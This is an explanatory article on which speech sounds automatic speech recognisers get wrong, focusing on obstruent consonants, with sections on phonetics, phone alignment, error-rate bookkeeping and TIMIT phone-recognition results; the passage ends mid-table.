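# Phoneme-level weaknesses of speech recognition models and the vulnerability of obstruent consonants

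## Speech sounds, recognisers and added noise

Automatic speech recognition is the conversion of recorded speech into text by computer, and the model that does this is called a recogniser. Recognisers get some speech sounds wrong more often than others. Noise that drowns out part of the recording, such as traffic or a fan, also affects some sounds more than others, and for some a tiny deliberate alteration is enough to change the transcript. Much of the research on these differences concerns obstruents, the consonants that a speaker makes by blocking or narrowing the flow of air, such as the first sounds of "pot", "see" and "church". Researchers disagree about whether obstruents are the weak class, partly because "weak" can mean several things.

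### The sounds of English

A phoneme is a unit of sound that distinguishes words in a language. In English, /p/ and /b/ are separate phonemes because "pat" and "bat" are different words. A phone is a speech sound as it is actually pronounced, and one phoneme can be pronounced as several different phones. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the phone labels for a recording of the sentence "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year". In that recording, the /t/ of "suit" is a catch in the throat and the /t/ of "water" is a quick tap of the tongue, though English speakers would call both a t. Spelling does not reliably indicate phonemes or phones, since the letter c stands for one sound in "cougar" and another in "cell".

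Phoneticians group speech sounds into broad classes by how the speaker produces them. *Speech Sounds of American English* (2003), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, gives American English a little over 40 sounds, divided into the classes below.

| Group | Class | Number | Example words | Character of the sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonorants | Vowels | 18 | beat, bat, boot | Regular, loud, fairly long |
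| Sonorants | Semivowels (glides and liquids) | 4 | wet, yet, red, let | Like a vowel, but weaker |
| Sonorants | Nasals | 3 | me, knee, sing | A hum through the nose |
| Obstruents | Stops | 6 | pot, tot, cot, bought, dot, got | Near-silence, then a burst |
| Obstruents | Fricatives | 8 | fee, thief, see, she, zoo | Sustained hiss or buzz |
| Obstruents | Affricates | 2 | church, judge | Near-silence, then a hiss |

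A sonorant is a sound made with freely flowing air and regular vibration of the vocal folds, the two small flaps of tissue in the larynx. Vowels and several consonants are sonorants, so "obstruent" and "consonant" are not interchangeable. The table leaves out one sound, the /h/ of "hat". Its turbulence arises at the vocal folds, with no narrowing further up, and the MIT slides put it in a class of its own. Anyone comparing obstruents with sonorants has to decide how to classify /h/.

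Sonorants and obstruents are also less sharply divided than a table suggests. The same slides rank sounds by sonority, roughly how vowel-like they are, from 10 for low vowels such as the one in "Bob" down to 1 for /p/, /t/ and /k/. Nasals score 5 and voiced fricatives such as /z/ score 4, so the two groups are only one step apart where they meet.

### What an obstruent looks like in a recording

In a stop, the speaker blocks the air completely, pressure builds up, and the air then escapes suddenly. A plot of the sound wave shows silence or near-silence followed by a small burst, as in both /b/ sounds in "baby". In a fricative, the air keeps flowing through a narrow gap and becomes turbulent, which makes the wave noisy and irregular for as long as the sound lasts. An affricate begins as a stop and ends as a fricative. The "ch" of "church", for example, starts as a /t/ and opens into the "sh"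 of "she".

Vowels are generally louder and longer than consonants, and they have a regular structure that obstruent noise lacks. The vocal folds open and close at a steady rate, producing a tone and harmonics at multiples of its frequency. A vibration of 115 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) produces harmonics at 230, 345 and 460 Hz, and so on. The throat and mouth amplify some of these harmonics and damp others. Each amplified band is called a formant, and moving the tongue changes the formants' frequencies. In one woman's recording of "she just had a baby", Jurafsky and Martin find the two lowest formants of the vowel in "she" at 540 and 2,581 Hz, and those of the vowel in "had" at about 930 and 1,860 Hz. A listener or a machine can identify a vowel largely from these two frequencies.

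Voicing is the vibration of the vocal folds, and it separates many pairs of obstruents. The /s/ of "sue" and the /z/ of "zoo" share a tongue position and a hiss, but the vocal folds vibrate only during /z/. In stops, several cues mark the contrast. A voiced stop such as /b/ often has a faint low murmur during the closure, while /p/ usually ends in a puff of breath, and the vowel's voicing starts later after /p/ than after /b/. These cues vary with position. English speakers drop the puff of breath after /s/, so the /p/ of "spot" lacks one of the cues that distinguish it from /b/.

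Place of articulation, the point at which the speaker narrows or closes the mouth, distinguishes "pot", "tot" and "cot". The lips close for /p/, the tip of the tongue closes against the ridge behind the upper teeth for /t/, and the back of the tongue closes against the soft palate for /k/. All three closures sound the same, because an unvoiced closure is silent. The cues to place are the burst and the shift in the neighbouring vowel's formants as the mouth opens. Because some of these cues are in the vowel, adding noise to the vowel may also make the stop harder to identify.

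One might therefore expect obstruents to be fragile. A vowel repeats its pattern (one in "she just had a baby" goes through ten cycles in under 39 milliseconds), so a listener who misses one cycle hears the next, whereas a stop burst happens only once. This argument fits some obstruents much better than others. The fricatives of "see", "zoo" and "she" tend to be stronger than those of "fee" and "thief", and unvoiced fricatives tend to last longer than voiced ones. This makes /s/ rather robust for a consonant, but an average over all obstruents combines it with sounds like the burst of a /p/.

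### From a sound wave to a word

When somebody says "dinner" into a microphone, the recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, commonly 16,000 a second. A word in natural conversation lasts about a quarter of a second on average, so "dinner" takes about 4,000 measurements. Most recognisers cut this list into overlapping frames, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, which gives about 25 frames for the word. The opening /d/ takes up a few frames and the first vowel several more.

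For each frame the usual next step is a spectrum, a measurement of how much energy the sound has at each frequency. The recogniser then pools the frequencies into 80 or 128 bands, spaced on the mel scale, which imitates human pitch perception:

mel(f) = 1127 · ln(1 + f/700)

where f is the frequency in Hz. The step from 500 to 1,000 Hz covers about 393 mels, and the step from 5,000 to 5,500 Hz only about 95. Low frequencies therefore get fine bands and high frequencies coarse ones. Engineers chose this on purpose. Jurafsky and Martin explain that low frequencies hold the formants, which are crucial for telling vowels and nasals apart, whereas the high-frequency information in stop bursts and fricative noise is less crucial for recognition. The standard input thus describes the region of many obstruent cues less finely than the region of the formants. Whether recognisers make more obstruent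 errors as a result is a separate matter, which only measurement can settle. Telephone lines go further and remove everything above 4,000 Hz.

Some newer models work from the raw sound wave instead of a spectrum. In the same textbook's chapter on recognition, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe two of them, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which learn from untranscribed speech. In HuBERT, a stack of small learned filters turns the wave into one vector (a list of numbers) for every 20 milliseconds. During training, the model learns to predict which kind of sound was in stretches of the input that are hidden from it. Developers then train it further on a smaller set of transcribed recordings so that it outputs letters.

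The recogniser passes its input features, whatever their type, to a neural network called the encoder, which produces a new vector for each short stretch of sound. Each vector also depends on the surrounding speech, usually the whole recording. Two methods of converting these vectors into text are common.

The first uses a decoder, a second network that writes the transcript piece by piece. Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, works like this. If X is the encoded sound and y₁, y₂, … are the letters or word pieces of the transcript, the decoder assigns the transcript the probability

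p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = p(y₁ | X) · p(y₂ | y₁, X) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

Every factor depends on both the sound and the text so far. The decoder is in effect a language model (a predictor of likely text) with access to a recording. Suppose a clattering plate covers the /d/ in "what are we having for dinner". The remaining sound fits "inner" about as well as "dinner", but the words before it make "dinner" far more likely, so the transcript is correct even though the consonant was inaudible. In the 1950s, Fry and Denes built a phoneme recogniser at University College London that already used the probability of one phoneme following another. It could recognise four vowels and nine consonants.

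The second way is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which assigns a letter or a blank to each encoded stretch of sound, then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. For "dinner", the raw output might be d, i, i, n, n, blank, n, e, r, r. Without the blank between the n's, the result would be "diner". CTC treats each output as independent of the others given the sound, so it does not learn a language model of its own, and developers usually add a separate one. Without that addition, a CTC recogniser's output shows more directly how the network classified the sounds, although its encoder can still use the neighbouring speech.

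A recogniser's output units affect how easily an experimenter can identify phoneme errors. The University of Toronto lecture *ASR and Dynamic Programming* (2026) uses the example of "a dog", which one system may return as two words, another as the phones AH, D, AO and G, and a third as the characters a, space, d, o and g. With a phone recogniser, an experimenter can compare the output with a hand-labelled reference and see directly that a /d/ became a /t/. A word recogniser such as Whisper outputs only text, so the experimenter has to infer the sounds from the written words. The decoder may already have corrected a poorly registered consonant, or replaced a whole word because of one.

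### Ordinary noise and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a recording, computed or searched for so that a recogniser gets the recording wrong. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026), a paper on defending speech recognisers, adds that the change should ideally be imperceptible. In symbols, a recogniser f turns a recording x into a transcript f(x), and the perturbation δ is a quiet signal for which f(x + δ) differs from f(x). Ordinary noise, such as traffic, a fan or other people talking, arises independently of the recogniser.

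Comparisons between sounds depend heavily on how the experimenter measures the size of a perturbation. Adding the same faint hiss to a loud vowel and to the weak /f/ of "fee" changes both by the same absolute amount, but the change to the /f/ is much larger relative to the original sound. A ranking of sounds by how small a perturbation suffices can therefore change with the measure used. The ranking also depends on the search method, because a search may find a perturbation that works but miss a smaller one.

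Experiments also differ in what the person computing the perturbation knows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one that assumes full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. For speech, the most important knowledge is of the recogniser's internal parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A black-box attack assumes little or no such knowledge, though the attacker may be able to submit recordings and see the output. NIST regards white-box tests chiefly as a way to examine the worst case, and black-box tests as closer to practice. A class of sounds that looks vulnerable in a white-box experiment may not be the one an outsider could exploit.

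### Four meanings of "weak on obstruents"

The statement that recognisers are weak on obstruents can be an answer to any of four questions.

1. Does the recogniser make more errors on obstruents in clean speech? The usual measure is the phone error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra phones against the number in the reference.
2. Does ordinary noise do more damage to obstruents? Here the quantity of interest is the rise in errors as the noise grows, which can be steep even for a sound with few errors in quiet.
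3. Do obstruents have greater adversarial sensitivity, meaning that a smaller deliberate change to them is enough to alter the transcript?
4. Do obstruents conceal added noise better from a human listener? This is a matter of masking, the effect by which one sound makes another inaudible, and it concerns the ear and not the recogniser.

The answers can differ. A recogniser could transcribe /s/ almost perfectly in quiet and in traffic, while the hiss of that same /s/ hid an added signal that would be obvious over a vowel. The /s/ would then be reliable for captioning but also useful to an attacker. Conversely, a faint /f/ might be lost in light traffic noise and still be too quiet to hide an added signal.

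## How errors on a class of sounds are counted

To count a recogniser's errors on obstruents, an experimenter compares the phones the recogniser returned with a reference list of the phones a phonetician heard in the recording. The two lists often differ in length. If the recogniser misses the second phone of a sentence, every later phone in its list sits one place too early, and comparing the lists position by position would count that one error as dozens. The experimenter therefore first aligns the lists by deciding which output phone corresponds to which reference phone.

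### Aligning one phrase

The usual criterion is edit distance, the smallest number of changes needed to turn the reference into the output. A change can be a substitution (one phone replaced by another), a deletion (a reference phone with no counterpart in the output) or an insertion (an output phone with no counterpart in the reference).

Suppose someone says "red cap" and the recogniser returns something like "reh cats". In the letter codes common in speech research, the reference is r, eh, d, k, ae, p and the output is r, eh, k, ae, t, s. Each cell in the table below holds the edit distance between the reference up to that row and the output up to that column.

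| | (start) | r | eh | k | ae | t | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(start)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **r** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **eh** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **d** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **k** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **ae** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **p** | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A program fills each cell with the cheapest of three options. It can come from the cell above and add 1 for a deletion, or from the cell to the left and add 1 for an insertion. It can also come diagonally, adding nothing if the two phones match and 1 if they differ. The last cell holds 3, so the phrase has three errors. To find out which three, the program remembers how it reached each cell and retraces its steps from the end. Jurafsky, in *Minimum Edit Distance*, calls this record a backtrace. It gives the following alignment:

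| Reference | r | eh | d | k | ae | p | – |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | r | eh | – | k | ae | t | s |
| **Label** | match | match | deletion | match | match | substitution | insertion |

A second alignment also has three errors. In that one the recogniser inserted the /t/ and replaced the /p/ with /s/, so a stop has turned into a fricative instead of another stop. Ties like this are common. *A Text-To-Text Alignment Algorithm for Better Evaluation of Modern Speech Recognition Systems* (Borgholt, Havtorn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "some things are worth noting", transcribed as "something worth nothing period". Eleven word alignments tie for the fewest errors, and the standard toolkit tested in the paper returns an arbitrary one of them.

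The alignment penalties are also a choice. NIST's scoring program assigns a penalty of 3 to an insertion or a deletion and 4 to a substitution. *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation* (Fisher and Fiscus, 1993) explains that these weights make the program choose a substitution over a deletion plus an insertion. Equal penalties have the same effect. The two schemes differ when the alternatives are two substitutions or one deletion and one insertion around a correct phone. Equal penalties then produce a tie, while the NIST weights select the alignment with the correct phone (6 against 8). Two laboratories can therefore get different counts of substitutions and deletions from the same transcripts.

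### Error rate and contribution

With S substitutions, D deletions and I insertions against a reference of N phones, the phone error rate (PER) is

PER = (S + D + I) / N × 100%

If a model makes one substitution, one deletion and one insertion on the six phones of "red cap", the PER is 50%. *The Faetar Benchmark* (2024), a test on a language with very little recorded speech, calculates PER for a whole test set by dividing the total number of errors by the total number of phones, so long utterances count for more than short ones. PER can exceed 100% because there is no limit on the number of insertions.

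Readers are most likely to make mistakes when they split the PER by class. The following example has 100 reference phones, 60 sonorants and 40 obstruents, and ignores insertions for now.

| Class | Phones | Errors | Contribution to PER | Own error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonorants | 60 | 9 | 9 points | 15% |
| Obstruents | 40 | 8 | 8 points | 20% |
| All | 100 | 17 | 17 points | 17% |

The sonorants contribute more error than the obstruents, although the recogniser is worse at obstruents. A class's contribution is its share of all phones multiplied by its own error rate, which gives 0.60 × 15% = 9 points for sonorants and 0.40 × 20% = 8 points for obstruents. A common class can therefore contribute a lot of error even if it is easy to recognise. Contributions are useful to an engineer who wants to lower the overall PER, but finding out whether obstruents are harder to recognise requires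 comparing error rates.

Papers do not always make clear whether the figure for a class is a rate or a contribution. Loweimi, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Phonetic Error Analysis of Raw Waveform Acoustic Models*, write the overall PER as the sum of the PERs of the classes. The class figures add up to the overall PER only if each is divided by the total number of phones, so they are contributions, although "PER of a class" sounds like a rate. A relative improvement within a class is the same percentage either way, because the denominator cancels.

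The 5-point gap in the table would also mean little in practice, because 100 phones are too few. If errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 60 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 40) ≈ 0.078

or almost 8 points. About 1,000 phones would be needed before a gap of 5 points reached two standard errors. Even that is optimistic. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* warns that errors on neighbouring words depend heavily on each other, and the same must hold for neighbouring phones, so the true uncertainty is larger.

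### Confusion matrices

A confusion matrix adds what the recogniser returned in place of each sound. Here is one that fits the same 100 phones, with invented details:

| Reference | Output: sonorant | Output: obstruent | Deleted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonorant | 57 (51 right, 6 wrong) | 1 | 2 | 60 |
| Obstruent | 1 | 37 (32 right, 5 wrong) | 2 | 40 |

Most class confusion matrices would show only the 57 sonorants and 37 obstruents that stayed in their class, which are 95% of the sonorants and 92.5% of the obstruents. The recogniser looks excellent by this measure because a /p/ recognised as a /t/ still counts as an obstruent.

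Other matrices leave out correct phones. Loweimi, Yue and colleagues build theirs from substitutions alone, so a high number on the diagonal means many mistakes within a class, not high accuracy. *BabAR* (2026), a study of a phoneme recogniser for young children's speech, divides each row by the number of substitutions for that phoneme. Of the substitutions for open vowels (those made with the mouth wide open), 54.2% went to mid vowels and 37.9% to other open vowels. These percentages show where the errors go but not how often they happen, so a phoneme the recogniser gets wrong once in a thousand times can have the same row as one it gets wrong half the time.

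Deleted and inserted phones have no counterpart in the alignment. *Phonetically-Augmented Discriminative Rescoring for Voice Search Error Correction* (2025) pairs each one with a gap symbol and counts these pairs like any others.

### How labels move errors between classes

An inserted phone has no matching reference phone, so it has no obvious class. The natural solution is to count it under the class of the phone that was output. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) does this for parts of speech, counting an inserted word under its own category. For phones, this choice can change the error rate considerably. If the recogniser in the example also inserted four obstruents, the obstruent error rate would rise from 20% to 30%, even though it handled the 40 obstruents in the reference no worse than before. *PEDBench* (2026), a benchmark for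 detecting pronunciation errors, avoids the problem by reporting insertions separately, per 1,000 phones spoken.

Stops raise a different difficulty because phoneticians often label their closure and burst separately, as in TIMIT, a widely used collection of read American English. Loweimi, Yue and colleagues count the closure under "silence", together with pauses. If a recogniser puts a vowel where the closure of a /p/ should be, the error is counted under silence, and stops appear to be recognised better than they are. Lovitt, Pinto and Hermansky (2007), in *On Confusions in a Phoneme Recognizer*, also merged closures into silence but then ignored silence in their analysis, so such an error would not be counted under any class.

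The flap, the quick /t/ of "water", is a voiced, uninterrupted sound with no proper burst, but Loweimi, Yue and colleagues group it with the stops. Comparing their results for stops with another laboratory's therefore requires knowing how each classified the flap. They also group /h/ with the semivowels, unlike the MIT slides.

Both English affricates are uncommon. When Loweimi, Yue and colleagues added layers that let their models use more of the surrounding speech, affricate errors on the test set rose by 22% in one model, stayed the same in the second and rose by 67% in the third. They attribute this variation to the small sample. If a class has nine errors, six more raise the count by two-thirds. Scorers also have to decide whether to treat an affricate as one unit, as *The Faetar Benchmark* does, or as a stop plus a fricative. If they treat it as two sounds, one missed "ch" counts as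 two errors.

Error counts also depend on how finely the labels divide the sounds. A recogniser that has to tell many similar vowels apart has more chances to be wrong than one that only has to identify a sound as a vowel. Lovitt and colleagues argue that some distinctions in the TIMIT labels are arbitrary, such as /s/ against /z/ at the end of a word, and that others may reflect the labeller's habits. When they merged the most confusable labels, reducing 52 phones plus silence to 35 classes, the PER fell from 41.8% to 34.2%. Nine of their fifteen merged groups are vowels or other sonorants, and four are obstruents. The choice of labels can therefore change how error rates for sonorants and obstruents compare, even when the recogniser stays the same.

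During training, a recogniser adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors over all the recordings, so errors on a rare phone, such as the middle consonant of "measure", have little effect on these adjustments. A high error rate on a rare phone may reflect a lack of examples rather than any difficulty in the sound itself. *Phonetic Error Analysis Beyond Phone Error Rate* (Loweimi, Carmantini and colleagues, 2023) therefore usefully compares each class's error rate with its frequency.

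### Scoring a recogniser that writes words

A recogniser such as Whisper outputs text, which the experimenter has to convert into phonemes. *Goodness-of-pronunciation without phoneme time alignment* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to look up each word in a pronouncing dictionary and use a model that predicts pronunciation from spelling for words the dictionary lacks. The experimenter converts the reference text the same way and aligns the two strings of phonemes.

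Counting phoneme errors corrects some oddities of word scoring. Transcribing "write" as "right" is a word error but not a phoneme error. Transcribing "cyclones" as "soy clones" makes two word errors but gets only one vowel wrong. Harrington and colleagues found "summer's" transcribed as "some of us", which is three errors in a standard word count. They counted it as one because the three words were an alternative transcription of the same stretch of sound.

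It also adds errors that no recogniser made. The speakers in that study were British, so with an American dictionary, "summer's" gets an r-coloured vowel that they may never have pronounced, and the scorer may count an extra mismatch with "some of us". *Deep Learning Techniques for Phoneme Recognition in Italian Children's Speech* (2026) offers a check for such errors. If two models make the same phoneme error and Whisper spelled the word correctly, the fault probably lies in the rules that turn spelling into phonemes.

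The harder problem is that a recogniser may infer a word from context. Alderete, Hui and Mohan (2025), in *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors*, ran WhisperX, a version of Whisper for long recordings, on 5,300 slips of the tongue from podcasts. Where the speaker had mispronounced a sound, WhisperX wrote the intended word 81% of the time and what the speaker had actually said 2% of the time. The program that sorted these outcomes was about 85% accurate. This result is good for captions, but it means that in a study of phonemes, a correct word is weak evidence that the recogniser registered each of its sounds.

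Context can also add sounds to a transcript. Ruiz and Federico (2019), in *Phonetically-Oriented Word Error Alignment for Speech Recognition Error Analysis in Speech Translation*, found "a day" transcribed as "today" and "crude leaf" as "crudely", and attribute these errors to the language model's bias towards likely words. Converted to phonemes, the first is an inserted /t/ and the second a deleted /f/. Both would count as obstruent errors, though the cause may have had little to do with obstruents. A recogniser may also produce words where people cannot make any out. Harrington and colleagues marked 69 stretches of their recordings as unintelligible, and the recogniser produced words for 57 of them. They left these out of the error analysis because they had no reference to score them against.

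### Alignments that take sound into account

Phonetics suggests how to break the tie in "red cap". /p/ and /t/ are both unvoiced stops and differ only in place, while /p/ and /s/ differ in place and manner, so the recogniser more probably confused /p/ and /t/. Researchers have used this kind of knowledge in alignment since at least 1986, when *Automatic text alignment for speech system evaluation* (Picone, Goudie-Marshall et al., 1986) aligned texts by the similarity of their phonemes. Fisher and Fiscus compared features such as voicing and looked for the alignment that changes the fewest. They showed 13 speech scientists 25 sentences, each aligned both ways and unlabelled, and the scientists preferred the feature-based version in 292 of 325 judgements.

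The best-known later method is POWER (Phonetically-Oriented Word Error Rate), which Ruiz and Federico presented at a 2015 workshop. It starts from an ordinary word alignment and picks out runs of adjacent errors. A text-to-speech program converts the words in each run to phonemes, with marks for word and syllable boundaries. POWER then aligns the phonemes. The two main rules are that vowels may pair only with vowels and consonants (including semivowels) only with consonants, and that boundary marks may not be substituted for anything. Finally, POWER reassembles the words, and can pair one word with several.

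A recogniser transcribed "anatomy" in one TED talk as "and that to me". Standard scoring pairs "anatomy" with "me" and counts the other three words as insertions, whereas the POWER scoring method pairs "anatomy" with the whole phrase. Over 580 utterances and eight recognisers, insertions made up 19.8% of errors under standard scoring and 9.8% under POWER, so about half of the apparent insertions were pieces of a longer word that the recogniser had mistranscribed. The overall error rate hardly changed.

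These methods also affect which confusions appear in a confusion matrix. POWER never pairs a vowel with a consonant, so confusions between the two are missing from the matrix and are counted as deletions and insertions instead. Lovitt and colleagues align phones by favouring substitutions that are already common in their data, which removes noise but also makes common confusions look more common. POWER's rules also leave the tie in "red cap" unresolved, because /p/, /t/ and /s/ are all consonants. Borgholt and colleagues have since outscored POWER with an aligner that works on letters, and two annotators modestly preferred its alignments across 124 examples. It too divides sounds only into vowels and consonants, so a feature-based alignment remains the better choice for questions about stops and fricatives. Some researchers also score the features themselves, as an articulatory error rate.

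### What a fair comparison holds constant

Even perfect counts would not show whether being an obstruent makes a sound hard to recognise, because obstruents differ from vowels in other ways, four of which need to be controlled for.

How often a sound occurs, in both the training data and the test, also affects its error count. *SimPhon Speech Test* (2025), which used a word recogniser to simulate listeners with and without hearing loss, reports frequent deletions of /s/, /n/ and two short vowels, and suggests that quieter or shorter phonemes are lost more easily. That may be right, but these sounds are also among the most common in English, so they would tend to have high raw error counts anyway.

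Sounds also differ in duration and loudness. A 100-millisecond vowel gives the recogniser ten frames' worth of new sound, while a 20-millisecond stop burst gives it two. Comparing long, loud vowels with short, faint consonants therefore mixes the effects of length and loudness with the effect of class.

The last factor is context, which includes the sound's position in the word, the neighbouring sounds and how easily the sound can be predicted from the words. Alderete and colleagues found that WhisperX handled slips somewhat better in the middle of a syllable than at its edges, though the difference was not statistically significant. The middle of a syllable is nearly always a vowel, so such a result could come from the position or from the class of sound. Nonsense syllables remove most of the help from vocabulary and grammar, but they are unlike normal speech.

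Where an experimenter cannot match sounds on all of this, a regression can estimate the effect of class with the rest held fixed:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁·obstruent + β₂·log(frequency) + β₃·duration + β₄·loudness + β₅·predictability

Here p is the probability of an error, "obstruent" is 1 or 0, and β₁ is the quantity of interest. Ruiz and Federico used a related model for the effect of word errors on translation, with extra terms for differences between utterances and between recognisers. Few stop bursts last as long as a typical vowel, and with so little overlap in duration, the model must extrapolate to cases that hardly exist.

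It also measures something narrower than the plain error rate does. If obstruents are hard to recognize only because they are short and faint, β₁ will be near zero, even though the consonants will still be missing from the captions.

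## Phone recognition tests on read English

Researchers have compared phone recognisers on TIMIT, a collection of read American English, since the early 1990s. Several of the labelling problems above come from this collection. Texas Instruments made the recordings and MIT transcribed them. *DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus CD-ROM* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993) describes 630 speakers from eight dialect regions, each reading ten sentences. Every speaker read two dialect sentences, one of them "she had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year". The other eight came from a pool of 450 compact sentences written at MIT and 1,890 varied ones chosen at Texas Instruments. The recordings last about five hours in total, according to the catalogue entry, *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus* (Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues, 1993).

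TIMIT is useful because its transcribers marked where each phone starts and ends. In one woman's reading of the dark suit sentence, the /d/ of "dark" is a 65-millisecond closure and a 26-millisecond burst, and the vowel after it lasts 131 milliseconds. Experimenters can therefore check a recogniser's output against what the speaker pronounced instead of guessing the sounds from spelling. TIMIT also has a fixed division into 462 training speakers and 168 test speakers, 24 of whom form the core test set, so results from different decades are roughly comparable. Developers still train on it. In October 2026, *PEDBench* compared four current models on acted speech. The model with the fewest substitutions, deletions and insertions was a general speech model further trained on TIMIT and synthetic speech.

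### The models and their overall error rates

In 2023, Loweimi and colleagues broke down the errors of recognisers that use filterbank features, the energies in mel-spaced frequency bands. These features discard part of the signal, including phase, the relative timing of the vibrations at different frequencies. In 2026, Loweimi and colleagues repeated the analysis on models that take the raw sound wave and learn their own filters, to see whether those models make different mistakes.

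The first layer of each model has 128 filters, each 129 samples (8 milliseconds) long. The researchers tried three kinds. In the plain convolutional version (CNN), the model learns all 129 numbers in every filter. In SincNet, each filter passes one band of frequencies and blocks the rest, so the model learns only its centre frequency and bandwidth. Sinc2Net's filters have triangular bands, which closely resemble those of the standard mel filterbank. Recurrent layers then run through the recording both forwards and backwards, carrying information from one moment to the next, so the model can use the whole sentence when it classifies a single phone.

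The researchers trained each model on TIMIT alone, and then again after pretraining on the Wall Street Journal corpus (WSJ), a larger collection of read newspaper text. These are the phone error rates on the test set:

| First stage | TIMIT only | Pretrained on WSJ |
|---|---|---|
| Filterbank (best system of 2023) | 14.1% | 13.1% |
| CNN | 15.8% | 12.3% |
| SincNet | 15.6% | 12.5% |
| Sinc2Net | 15.3% | 12.6% |

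Sinc2Net's 15.3% was the best result for any raw-waveform model trained only on TIMIT, and the CNN's 12.3% was the best overall. The ranking of the three raw-waveform models reverses after pretraining, but the reversal may be due to chance. If the test set is the 24-speaker core set, it has 192 sentences and about 6,700 phones, so the standard error is about 0.4 points even if errors are independent. The gaps between the three models are about that size. The gains from pretraining, 2.7 to 3.5 points, are much larger.

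The filterbank system performs better than the learned-filter system when training data is limited, but worse when there is more. Loweimi and colleagues attribute this to the front end, since the rest of the network is the same. However, the filterbank system also received three pitch-related measurements, which are relevant to voicing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between mel bands and learned filters.

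### Vowels probably do worse than consonants

Loweimi and colleagues group 39 phone labels in three ways. The finest grouping has eight classes: stops (7 labels), fricatives (7), affricates (2), nasals (3), semivowels (5), vowels (9), diphthongs (5) and silence (1). A diphthong is a vowel that glides from one quality to another, as in "boy". The second grouping has three classes: consonants, vowels (including diphthongs) and silence. The third divides the labels into voiced, unvoiced and silence. None of the three groupings directly separates obstruents from sonorants.

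A chart in the 2026 study by Loweimi and colleagues compares the filterbank and CNN models class by class. Each bar shows how much a class contributes to the overall PER, not the error rate within that class, so a class could have the tallest bar simply because it is common.

The published gains from pretraining allow a rough estimate of how the errors divide between consonants and vowels. Pretraining lowered the CNN model's test PER by 3.5 points, from 15.8% to 12.3%. Consonant errors fell by 35.3%, errors on vowels and diphthongs fell by 8.9%, and silence errors did not change. If consonants originally contributed c points and vowels v points, then

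0.353c + 0.089v = 3.5

If silence contributed nothing, consonants and vowels each contributed about 7.9 of the 15.8 points. If silence contributed one point, consonants contributed about 8.3 and vowels 6.5. The same calculation for the other two models, and for the development set (the recordings used for tuning), puts the consonants' share between about a third and three-fifths. Vowels and diphthongs thus account for roughly half of all errors.

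Vowels make up less than half of the sounds. The labelled dark suit sentence has 14 vowels and 17 other sounds, excluding closures and glottal stops, and consonants outnumber vowels in English generally. Vowels therefore probably have a higher error rate than consonants, as well as accounting for a large share of the errors. This estimate is rough, and the consonants in it include nasals and semivowels as well as obstruents.

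This comparison somewhat favors stops, because their closures count as silence. In the /d/ of "dark", the closure makes up more than two-thirds of the sound. Even so, the results don't suggest that obstruents are the weak class in clean, read speech.

Recognition rates also vary widely within each class. *Study of Phonemes Confusions in Hierarchical Automatic Phoneme Recognition System* (Amami and Ellouze, 2015) gives a rate for each phone, using an older kind of classifier on one TIMIT dialect region. With the usual grouping of phones, the classifier recognised 56% of /s/ sounds but only 7% of the "th" in "thief". Among vowels, it recognised 74% of those in "she" and none of those in "book". These results are poor by modern standards, and the researchers attribute some of the failures to a lack of examples, but the differences still show that a class average is a poor guide to how well a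 particular sound is recognised.

### Which sounds replace which

The 2026 models' substitution errors fall into two clusters. Stops and fricatives replace each other, and so do vowels, diphthongs and semivowels. Loweimi and colleagues explain the first cluster by shared cues to place of articulation and by the noisiness of both kinds of sound. The sounds in the second cluster are all made with a fairly open vocal tract, and listeners tell them apart mainly by how the formants move.

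When the CNN model with recurrent layers substitutes one phone for another, it replaces consonants with other consonants 82% of the time and vowels with other vowels or diphthongs 88% of the time. Voicing seems much less stable. Substitutes for voiced phones are also voiced 89% of the time, but substitutes for unvoiced phones are unvoiced only 46% of the time.

Much of the difference between the 46% for unvoiced phones and the figure for voiced phones comes from the sizes of the groups, so it is not by itself evidence of a special weakness in unvoiced obstruents such as /p/ and /s/. Only 8 of the 39 labels are unvoiced, and 30 are voiced. A model that picked its wrong answers at random from the other 38 labels would replace an unvoiced phone with another unvoiced phone 18% of the time (7 in 38), and a voiced phone with another voiced phone 76% of the time (29 in 38). The 46% is two and a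 half times the chance figure, so the models retain some information about voicing even when they get an unvoiced phone wrong. Many unvoiced obstruents also have a voiced partner that is otherwise nearly identical, as /s/ has /z/, which makes confusing the two a natural mistake.

The models confuse silence mainly with consonants, partly because a stop's closure is labelled as silence while the burst right beside it is labelled as a stop. Loweimi and colleagues add that closures and weak fricative noise resemble silence because they have little energy and no regular pitch. These confusions remained after pretraining, and consonants made up an even larger proportion of the substitutions for silence.

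### Recurrent layers and extra training speech

Loweimi and colleagues measured how much adding the recurrent layers and pretraining on WSJ each reduced the errors in every class. The table averages their results over the three front ends. A negative number means that errors increased.

| Class | Recurrent layers: development | Recurrent layers: test | Pretraining: development | Pretraining: test |
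|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 10% | 8% | 18% | 29% |
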